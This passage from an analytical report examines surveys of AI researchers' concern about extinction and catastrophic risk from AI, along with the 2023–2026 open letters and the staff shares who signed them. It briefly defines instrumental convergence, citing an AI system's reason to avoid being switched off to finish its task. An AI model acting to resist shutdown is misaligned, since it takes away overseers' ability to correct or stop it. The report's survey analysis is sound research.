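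Drop-out could therefore help explain the fall in the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the loss of unworried people should also have inflated the 2022 answers to the direct questions about extinction, and those answers hardly changed between the surveys. A real rise in concern could have cancelled the effect on the extinction questions alone, but that seems unlikely. More likely, something specific to the five-outcome question also contributed to the fall.

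### More venues, new researchers and regional differences

Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four venues in 2023 mattered by comparing that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, with those who had not. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by three months. Their forecasts for full automation of labour differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year shift between the surveys. For narrower tasks, the difference was under half a year in all but a handful of cases.

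That check covers dates, not the probability of extinction. Grace notes in the *FAQ* that the six-venue sample and the previous year's two-venue sample gave similar answers on extinction. But to treat this as evidence that the venues agree, we have to assume that opinion didn't change between the surveys, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. Less worried authors from the new venues could have offset a real rise in concern among the others.

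If the mean among authors from the original conferences (58% of the 2023 sample) had risen by 4 points, from 15.7% to 19.7%, authors from the other conferences would need to have averaged 11.4% to produce the overall figure of 16.2%. A gap of more than 8 points would be surprising because the two groups agree so closely about timelines, although people who agree about timelines can still differ in how concerned they are. AI Impacts could settle the matter by publishing the extinction answers of the NeurIPS and ICML authors separately.

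Newcomers can also move the average in a fast-growing field. If 100 researchers give a mean of 15% and 20 newcomers give a mean of 25%, the overall mean rises to 16.7%.

Newcomers to machine learning seem slightly more worried than more experienced researchers. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54.4% of those who had spent five or more years in their field. Since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, the figure for the less experienced half must be around 61%. This gap of about 7 points has little effect on the overall figure, which would have risen by only 0.7 points if newcomers' share of respondents had grown by ten percentage points in a single year.

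The survey also missed nearly everyone who entered the field because of ChatGPT, since the people invited in 2023 had published in 2022, before the chatbot could have had much effect. If these newcomers were more or less worried than earlier researchers, the difference could show up only from the 2024 round onwards.

Region makes a bigger difference to individual answers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. The Asian group also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Since people in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as invited authors in general, Grace argues that a perfectly representative survey would produce higher estimates of risk.

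The share of respondents who studied in Asia affects the comparison between years only if it changed. They made up about 39% of those who forecast HLMI in 2023 and reported where they had studied. If adding AAAI and IJCAI had raised that share by ten percentage points, and if their mean is 5 points higher than other respondents', as their median is, the survey's mean would have gone up by half a point. An increase in the share therefore can't hide a rise in concern, and a similar decrease could hide only a small one.

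Similarly, a sample with more people who had thought a lot about the subject would show more concern. The median extinction probability was modestly higher among those who had thought a lot about it than among those who had thought little (9% against 5%). Grace and colleagues report a much wider gap on the five-outcome question, where 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance.

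These percentages conflict with another result in the same appendix, a median of 5% for people who had thought more. The median could not be 5% if 71% of the same people answered above 10%. Unless the two figures describe different groups, at least one must be wrong, so the comparison between 9% and 5% is safer to rely on.

### Question order and wording

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or ordered. AI Impacts kept the wording of its main questions almost identical in 2022 and 2023, but it changed the order and flow and added some new questions.

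One of the additions asks how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. Half of the 2023 respondents saw this list before the survey first mentioned extinction. Reading it may have made them more worried. It may also have made less drastic harms more vivid, leading them to move probability from "extremely bad" to "bad". There is little sign of that shift. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an "on balance bad" outcome rose by one point, while the neutral and "on balance good" outcomes gained three points each. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the list, so comparing the two halves would measure its effect directly.

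The five-outcome question also seems to have come earlier in the survey in 2023 than in 2022. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered it. In 2022, only 76% did, close to the 73% who finished the survey, which suggests that many people quit before reaching it. Those who did reach it in 2022 had probably also answered more questions about the future of AI first. The change of position could have contributed to the fall from 14% to 9%, and it would explain why the direct extinction questions show no similar drop.

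In both 2022 and 2023, the question about extinction from loss of control received a higher mean answer than the general question about extinction from AI, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 gap might be due to chance. With the larger samples of 2023, the gap was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 5.5, so chance is no longer a good explanation. Naming a specific cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The gap is several times larger than the half-point rise in the general question's mean between the two years, so comparisons across years are reliable only when the wording is the same.

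AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to both questions to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Grace considers the resulting ambiguity one of the survey's real weaknesses, since nobody knows how much of a typical 5% estimate refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

The wording was the same in 2022 and 2023, so it could distort the change only if people began to read it differently. After the public statement on extinction in May 2023, some respondents may have focused on the word "extinction" and overlooked broader outcomes they would have included a year earlier. This would lower the 2023 answers, but it is speculation. Because the wording covers both extinction and loss of control, the total could also stay steady while concern shifted from one to the other.

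Respondents in 2023 might also have remembered the published 2022 results. The invitation linked to past surveys, and the second point in AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 results gives the median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Grace doubts that recipients learned much from the links, because the linked page takes a while to get to extinction. But the press had also reported the survey's findings. Anyone unsure what to answer could have settled on a familiar number, which would make any change since 2022 look smaller.

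### Does 5% mean 5%?

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a large effect of wording when they asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. When people answered in percentages, their median was 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, so the first median was about 750,000 times the second. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

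If machine learning researchers are equally sensitive, a median of 5% says little about what they believe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect quantitative training to limit it. In the *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that it undermines the results:

- Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and not 5%.
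- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that these are also clumsy attempts to express a minuscule chance.
- People who have thought a lot about AI risk, and so have probably compared it with other unlikely events, give similar or higher numbers than those who haven't.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the answers it produces aren't necessarily more accurate than ordinary ones.

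An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, took a similar view in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee thought the experts in the institute's forecasting tournament were less susceptible than the public because most of them had already thought through their views. This reasoning applies less well to the AI Impacts sample, which includes many people who had given the subject little thought.

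Grace's first two points are good reasons to think that most people who write 5% don't mean one in a million. The problem is even smaller for the comparison between years, because AI Impacts asked for percentages both times. Any inflation from the format should affect both averages.

Percentages could still hide a change among the least worried researchers. Someone whose estimate of extinction risk rose from one in a million to one in a thousand might well write 0% in both years. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this hardly affects the median or the mean, but it means the survey can't detect growing concern among researchers who still consider extinction very unlikely.

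### Cleaning the data

AI Impacts discards nonsensical answers before calculating the averages. This barely affects the extinction results, since Grace and colleagues removed only two extinction answers in 2023, both outside 0% to 100%.

Forecasts of dates need more cleaning. Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of them in 2023 and 4% in 2022, mostly because the answers were incomplete or gave lower probabilities for later years. In 2023 they replaced "never" with 100 million years, while in 2022 they used the latest date anyone else had given. These choices matter little compared with a 13-year shift. The 2023 results hardly depended on the value used for "never", and when the team reprocessed the 2022 data with improved code, the date for an even chance of HLMI moved by only one year, from 2059 to 2060.

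### Direction and strength of each bias

The table shows whether each possible bias would raise or lower the measured change in concern from 2022 to 2023, and so whether it could create a false rise or hide a real one.

| Possible bias | Effect on the measured change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More drop-out in 2022 | Down, if the leavers were less worried | Strong that drop-out differed (27% against 5%); no direct evidence about the leavers' views |
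| Refusals by sceptics, keenness among the worried | Either way, and only if the pattern changed | Anecdotal; no matching check on non-respondents in 2022 |
| Payment of $50 in 2023 | Down, if the 2022 offer was smaller | Weak; payment raises response rates, but the 2022 terms are unclear |
| Four extra venues | Either way | Weak; a gap of over 8 points would be needed to hide a 4-point rise |
| More newcomers to the field | Slightly up | Moderate that newcomers are more worried, but the difference is small |
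| Change in the share who studied in Asia | Up if the share grew, down if it shrank | Good that answers differ by region; no comparison of the shares in each year |
| Change in how much respondents had thought about AI risk | Up if more had thought about it | Moderate that answers differ; no comparison between years |
| New question order in 2023 | Unknown for extinction; possibly down for "extremely bad" outcomes | Good that the order changed; its effect is untested |
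| The phrase about disempowerment | None, unless people began to read it differently | Weak; the wording was identical |
| Memory of the 2022 results | Towards no change | Plausible but untested |
| Answers in percentages | Little on the averages, but hides changes among people near 0% | One striking experiment on the public; untested on these researchers |
| Data cleaning | Almost none for extinction, about a year for timelines | Good |

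## What other surveys of AI researchers found

Other surveys of AI researchers have reported headline results on severe risks ranging from 3% to 78%. The lowest figure is the share who named existential risk when asked what one thing worries them most about AI, and the highest is the share who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The spread comes mostly from how the questions were worded and partly from who answered.

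These surveys provide a rough check on the AI Impacts results, and one from 2019 helps show when support for safety research grew. They can't show whether concern rose after 2022, because none of the teams asked similar groups of researchers the same question before and after spring 2023.

### Direct questions before ChatGPT

In autumn 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML and received 524 replies, a response rate of 17%. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the probabilities that respondents gave to five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, the same scale that AI Impacts uses. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

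The 2019 median was lower than the 5% AI Impacts found in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this may not mean that concern dipped and then recovered, because Zhang's team asked about a less capable machine. Their definition required AI to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents may have seen less danger in the weaker version. Medians can also exaggerate small differences. Even if concern rose after 2019, AI Impacts had recorded the higher figure by August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

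Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive barely differed between these surveys. Zhang's respondents gave a 50% chance of it by 2060, almost the same date AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2022. Her team also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change could be due to chance. These results show no sign that researchers in 2019 thought powerful AI was closer than they had in 2016.

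The same survey helps date the rise in support for safety research. AI Impacts found that support rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but couldn't date the rise more closely. In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents said that AI safety should have a higher priority than it did. If the questions are close enough to compare, nearly all of the rise had happened by October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Researchers became more supportive of safety research while their timelines hadn't shortened and their estimates of an extremely bad outcome hadn't risen.

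The best-known result from another team comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022 and published that August. Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of AI that deals with human language, and ChatGPT grew out of it. Of the 480 people who took part, 327 were in the target population, meaning they had published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. These 327 were about 5% of everyone eligible.

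In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Many people first heard of this result in April 2023, when Stanford University's annual AI Index reproduced it. Press coverage therefore appeared within weeks of GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause, and readers could easily have mistaken the result for a reaction to those events. Improve the News' *Survey*, a short item from that year, has a headline saying that 36% of researchers "fear" a "nuclear level" catastrophe. It also describes nearly three-quarters of researchers as believing that AI could "soon" bring revolutionary change to society. The question was about this century, and the researchers answered it five months before ChatGPT came out.

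"Fear" is also too strong, because someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% might well call it plausible. But some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison than all-out nuclear war, so 36% may understate how many were seriously worried about AI. The statement also covers more than extinction or permanent disempowerment. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing either, and a badly designed military system far less intelligent than a human could start one.

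AI Impacts began its 2022 survey as Michael and colleagues were finishing their NLP survey. In the AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 10% chance, 12 percentage points more than the 36% in the NLP survey. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and researchers did not change their minds in a few weeks. The two teams asked different people different questions, which was enough to produce a gap larger than any change in concern that AI Impacts measured between 2022 and 2023. If the NLP survey had come from 2022 and the AI Impacts survey from 2024, the difference would have looked like good evidence of rising concern.

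Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement, and some of the guesses were badly wrong. For example, 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the average guess was 47%. Researchers who report that everyone around them has become more worried may be right, but there is reason for caution, because people in this field can misjudge their peers this badly even on a question they discuss all the time.

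The median AI expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3.9%, according to a report in *The Economist* cited in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023). The tournament, organised by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others, counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. AI Impacts kept it off its main list of expert surveys because of doubts about the sample. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of its researchers, had received an invitation as an AI expert although he wasn't one. Still, 3.9% is close to the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, which also count outcomes where humanity survives but permanently loses power.

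### Should researchers be concerned?

Field's survey of 111 people is the main direct survey about catastrophic risk conducted after 2023, apart from those by AI Impacts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. The paper doesn't give the survey's dates, but it can't have been before June 2024, because some respondents had to read an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which came out that month.

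Of the 111 respondents to Field's survey, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the body of the paper), with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and even if all of them agreed, so did about 75% of the others. The result therefore doesn't depend on the specialists Field recruited through a fellowship, although people who care about the subject may have been more willing to reply.

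Agreement doesn't show that respondents expect a catastrophe, since 43% of the same sample called such risks overstated and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

Field also tested whether respondents knew AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could finish its task afterwards.

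In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. The detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while the other 37% knew at least a little about it. AI alignment, the broader problem of how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, was better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

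Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were somewhat more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also be reversed, because people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, would also produce some correlation by themselves.

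Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts to test whether a good argument would change their minds, as it should if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. Three texts warned about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

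This experiment could have detected only a large effect, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on the five-point scale, so a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would be more precise, but the groups would still be very small. Respondents found Russell's extract the most convincing of the four. That fits with the idea that researchers listen to a respected colleague, but it doesn't show that he changed their minds.

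### One worry out of many

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) chose not to ask for probabilities. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if expertise gave them special knowledge of the future, and that its questions leave little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their survey, run from University College London (UCL), included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

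The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team offered no payment.

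Of those invited, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace and colleagues put the rate at 4% because the analysed responses come to 4.3% of the people invited.

A total of 3,718 people answered the open question. After automated sorting failed, the researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. They put 3.4% of the answers, from about 126 people, under existential risk. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so the widely reported figure of 3% is accurate.

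The five most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the impact on jobs (7.1%) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, but this makes it look more marginal than it was, because worries were so scattered. Bias ranked eighth with 4.5%, only about one percentage point more than existential risk, and 3.8% named inequality. Only 1.4% said nothing worried them.

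The 3.4% depends partly on where the researchers drew the line between categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the work from the point of view of the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Four others are close to existential risk:

- Alignment and control (4.0%), with the example of using AI for high-stakes decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests".
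- Advanced AI (2.0%), which covers superintelligent or sentient systems.
- Safety (1.6%), for unspecified fears that AI is unsafe.
- Disempowerment (1.0%), meaning that people lose agency or purpose because of automation.

Adding all four categories to existential risk gives 12%. The true total must be a little lower because some answers fell into more than one category, and it includes worries unrelated to catastrophe, such as an AI system making poor decisions about loans. The share of researchers whose main worry was catastrophic loss of control is therefore between 3.4% and 12%.

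Even 12% is far below the 38% of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023. The main reason is that an open question about one worry requires respondents to choose among all the risks they see. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks misinformation is already damaging elections could reasonably name misinformation, and the survey would not record the 5% estimate.

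The UCL survey shows how large this effect can be. In a separate question, respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. In answer to the open question, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy.

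If a list had the same effect on existential risk as on misinformation, 3.4% would become about 30%, close to the 36% in the NLP survey. This is only an illustration, because misinformation is easy to select from a list and the same multiplier may not apply to extinction. But it shows that the 3.4% and the results of direct questions could easily come from researchers with the same views.

O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and say that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The survey supports their claim about researchers' priorities, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, compared with 3.4% that mentioned existential risk. It doesn't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because the survey had no question about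 how likely it was.

Karanam also suggests that the language of existential risk has moved from a niche Silicon Valley ideology into the mainstream. That may be true, but the survey can't show it because there are no earlier answers to the same question. The 3.4% who named existential risk could be a large increase or a large decrease since 2021.

The UCL team left the term AGI undefined, and 51% of respondents agreed that it is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. So even if the whole field came to see AGI as inevitable and answered as the current believers do, only about 5% would name such risks. Such a shift in belief would hardly show in answers to an open question, although it might greatly change the answers to a direct one.

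Researchers' general optimism is also weak evidence of how worried they are. Tech Brew reports that 54% of the UCL sample thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Many of them could believe that the benefits outweigh the risks and still be very concerned.

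### How fast AI should advance

The UCL team also asked respondents whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, 29% agreed and about four in ten disagreed. The team ran the survey before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The UCL result is compatible with no change in opinion since the AI Impacts survey nine months earlier, in October 2023. In that survey, 34.7% of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 26.9% preferred the current speed. About four in ten UCL respondents disagreed that AI should advance "as quickly as possible", which is roughly five points above the 34.7%. But people who are happy with the current speed can also disagree with the UCL statement, so up to 61.6% of AI Impacts respondents might have disagreed with it if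 asked.

Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though the researchers who want speed may not be the same ones who have this worry.

Field asked when people should build AGI, with four options: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Answers in the small industry group varied more, and about a third preferred rapid development. Respondents showed little agreement within either group or between the two.

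The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, polled its community for a presidential panel that reported in March 2025, and 475 people answered. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled.

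Doubts about current methods help explain why many researchers were not more alarmed. In the AAAI poll, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, 27% in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it. People with these doubts can watch today's systems improve quickly without becoming much more worried about extinction. Both polls predate the advances of 2026, so these shares may have changed a good deal since.

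*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This seems to show much stronger support for slowing down than AI Impacts' 34.7%, and would be a rise of at least 15 points in three years.

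Chance alone probably couldn't produce a 15-point gap. AI Impacts had 675 answers to its question, and if the new survey had 500, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. But it is unclear who ran the new survey, whom they invited and exactly what they asked. Any of these could account for the gap, especially if many respondents were safety researchers, who in Field's sample leaned towards building AGI later.

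The wording may matter just as much. AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole, and "much slower" was the slowest option. A researcher who uses machine learning to study proteins might want progress in general to continue at full speed but want a handful of companies to stop building ever larger models. She would count towards the majority in November 2026 but not towards AI Impacts' 34.7%. AI Impacts also asked only which speed would make respondents most optimistic, not whether they favoured a slowdown.

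The new result could be the first real sign of a large shift, so it shouldn't be dismissed, but it is weak evidence until the sample and the wording are clear. Even a perfectly matched question would show only that opinion changed at some point between October 2023 and November 2026. Events during those three years, rather than the warnings of spring 2023, could have caused the change.

### Is there a valid before-and-after pair?

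Measuring a change in concern requires two surveys with the same question and similar ways of finding respondents, one before the relevant events and one after. The table lists pairs of surveys that are tempting to compare and the change each pair seems to show.

| Earlier result | Later result | Apparent change | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome | AI Impacts, 2023: median of 5% | Concern more than doubled | AI Impacts had already found 5% in summer 2022, and the definitions of human-level AI differ |
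| NLP Metasurvey, 2022: 36% find a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible | Field, mid-2024 or later: 77% say researchers should be concerned | Up 41 points | One question is about what could happen, the other about researchers' duties |
| NLP Metasurvey, 2022: 36%, as above | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: 3.4% name existential risk | Down 33 points | Agreeing with a statement is much easier than naming it as the main worry |
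| AI Impacts, 2023: 34.7% prefer slower progress | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: about 40% against the fastest possible development | Up 5 points | Both came after spring 2023, and people content with the current speed can be in the 40% |
| AAAI, 2025: 70% against halting AGI research until full control is possible | Sandle, 2026: more than half for slowing or stopping frontier AI | Majority reversed | Somebody can oppose a halt and support a slowdown |

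Concern could therefore seem to have doubled or almost vanished since the NLP Metasurvey, depending on the later survey chosen for comparison.

Surveys of AI safety specialists can mislead in the same way. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit of AI safety leaders gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the AI Impacts median, but the attendees chose to work on the problem because they think it is serious, so the figure doesn't belong in a series about machine learning researchers. AI Impacts also lists surveys of safety and governance specialists separately from surveys of AI experts.

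None of the other pairs of surveys can be validly compared, so the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 are the only large before-and-after comparison. The other surveys do add support for the view that concern about catastrophe was fairly common before ChatGPT. Michael and colleagues recruited from a different part of the field than AI Impacts did and asked a very different question, yet more than a third of their respondents found a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible.

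Another team could repeat the NLP Metasurvey to get a second comparison. Its question about catastrophe is short, and its rule for choosing respondents is easy to apply again. With another 327 answers, the margin of error on the change since 2022 would be about 7 points, and the survey would have a four-in-five chance of clearly detecting a real rise of 10 or 11 points. The field has grown since 2022, so the new sample would include many people who joined after ChatGPT. Separating them from researchers who were already publishing in 2022 would show whether any rise came from newcomers.

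## What open letters and public warnings reveal about researchers' views

In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the danger of losing control of AI. The larger number of signatures doesn't establish that concern rose, because the two groups signed different texts, the organisers approached different people, and nobody published a count of those who refused. Letters like these are good evidence of what some researchers will say in public, but weak evidence of what researchers in general believe or how those beliefs have changed.

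### Four statements with different demands

In its open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could add their name online. The signatories included the businessman Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

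The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, made no such demand. Its signatories agreed only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had not signed the March letter, signed this one. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) described the signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, but the published list also has a section for "other notable figures", including Bill Gates and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory's identity by email or personal contact.

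In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did politicians, religious leaders and entertainers. Because the list was open to the public, one can infer almost nothing about researchers' views from the number of signatures.

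Only *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) limited its signatories to employees of frontier AI companies. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results, because companies may soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that research deliberately. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

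A researcher could easily sign the last of these statements but not the call for a ban, so differences in the number of signatories don't measure changes in concern. People who sign the same statement can also hold very different views. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the July list on its first day, when it had 1,134 signatories and 70 comments. Among the signatories, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI "could do more harm than good", but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Nate Kratzer of Meta considered good outcomes the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

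Signing the May 2023 statement also required less alarm than its wording suggests. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably think that reducing it should be a global priority. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so signatories were not necessarily more worried than the typical researcher.

### What share of the companies' staff signed?

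Open letters have no response rate, unlike surveys, whose organisers know how many people they invited. The best substitute is to compare the signatories with the workforce they came from.

For July 2026, the number of signatories can be roughly compared with their employers' headcounts. In akrolsmir's copy, 1,054 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's headcount, and *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (Republic World, 2026) gives OpenAI's. For Google, the sensible comparison is with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025) gives the laboratory's headcount.

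| Company | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About 5,300 (September 2026) | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (March 2026) | 7% |
| Google | 191 | 5,600 at Google DeepMind (September 2025) | 3% |
| All three | 1,054 | About 15,400 | 7% |

If the same proportion of the full 1,171 came from these three companies, that would be about 1,090 people, still 7% of the workforce.

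The headcounts come from different dates, and all three employers were growing fast. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it had roughly 4,460 in late July, and 12% of them signed. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, and if it was halfway there by July, its share was 5%. The figure for Google is probably too high, because some of its signatories work outside DeepMind, for example in its cloud business. With reasonable allowances for all this, the overall share is between 6% and 8%.

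That is a share of all employees, not of researchers. The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive, and the headcounts include many more people in nontechnical jobs. If half the employees did technical work and all the signatories were among them, about 14% of technical staff would have signed.

The other 93% of employees didn't necessarily disagree with the statement. Some may never have seen it, and others may have thought it too weak or disliked the idea of involving the US government. By 30 July, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories, 139 (12%) more than on the first day, two days earlier. Presumably more people had heard about the statement, rather than changed their minds about AI.

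Hiring can also increase the number of signatories while opinion stays the same. If one in ten Anthropic employees had always been willing to sign a text like this, that would have been about 94 people at the end of 2024 and 530 by September 2026.

Anthropic employees made up 47% of the July signatories. The company's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and it has always attracted people who worry about AI, so its employees don't represent the wider field well. The AI Impacts survey reaches thousands of academics who had no opportunity to sign.

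### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views by the following day, which shows public interest but not how many researchers agreed.

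Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

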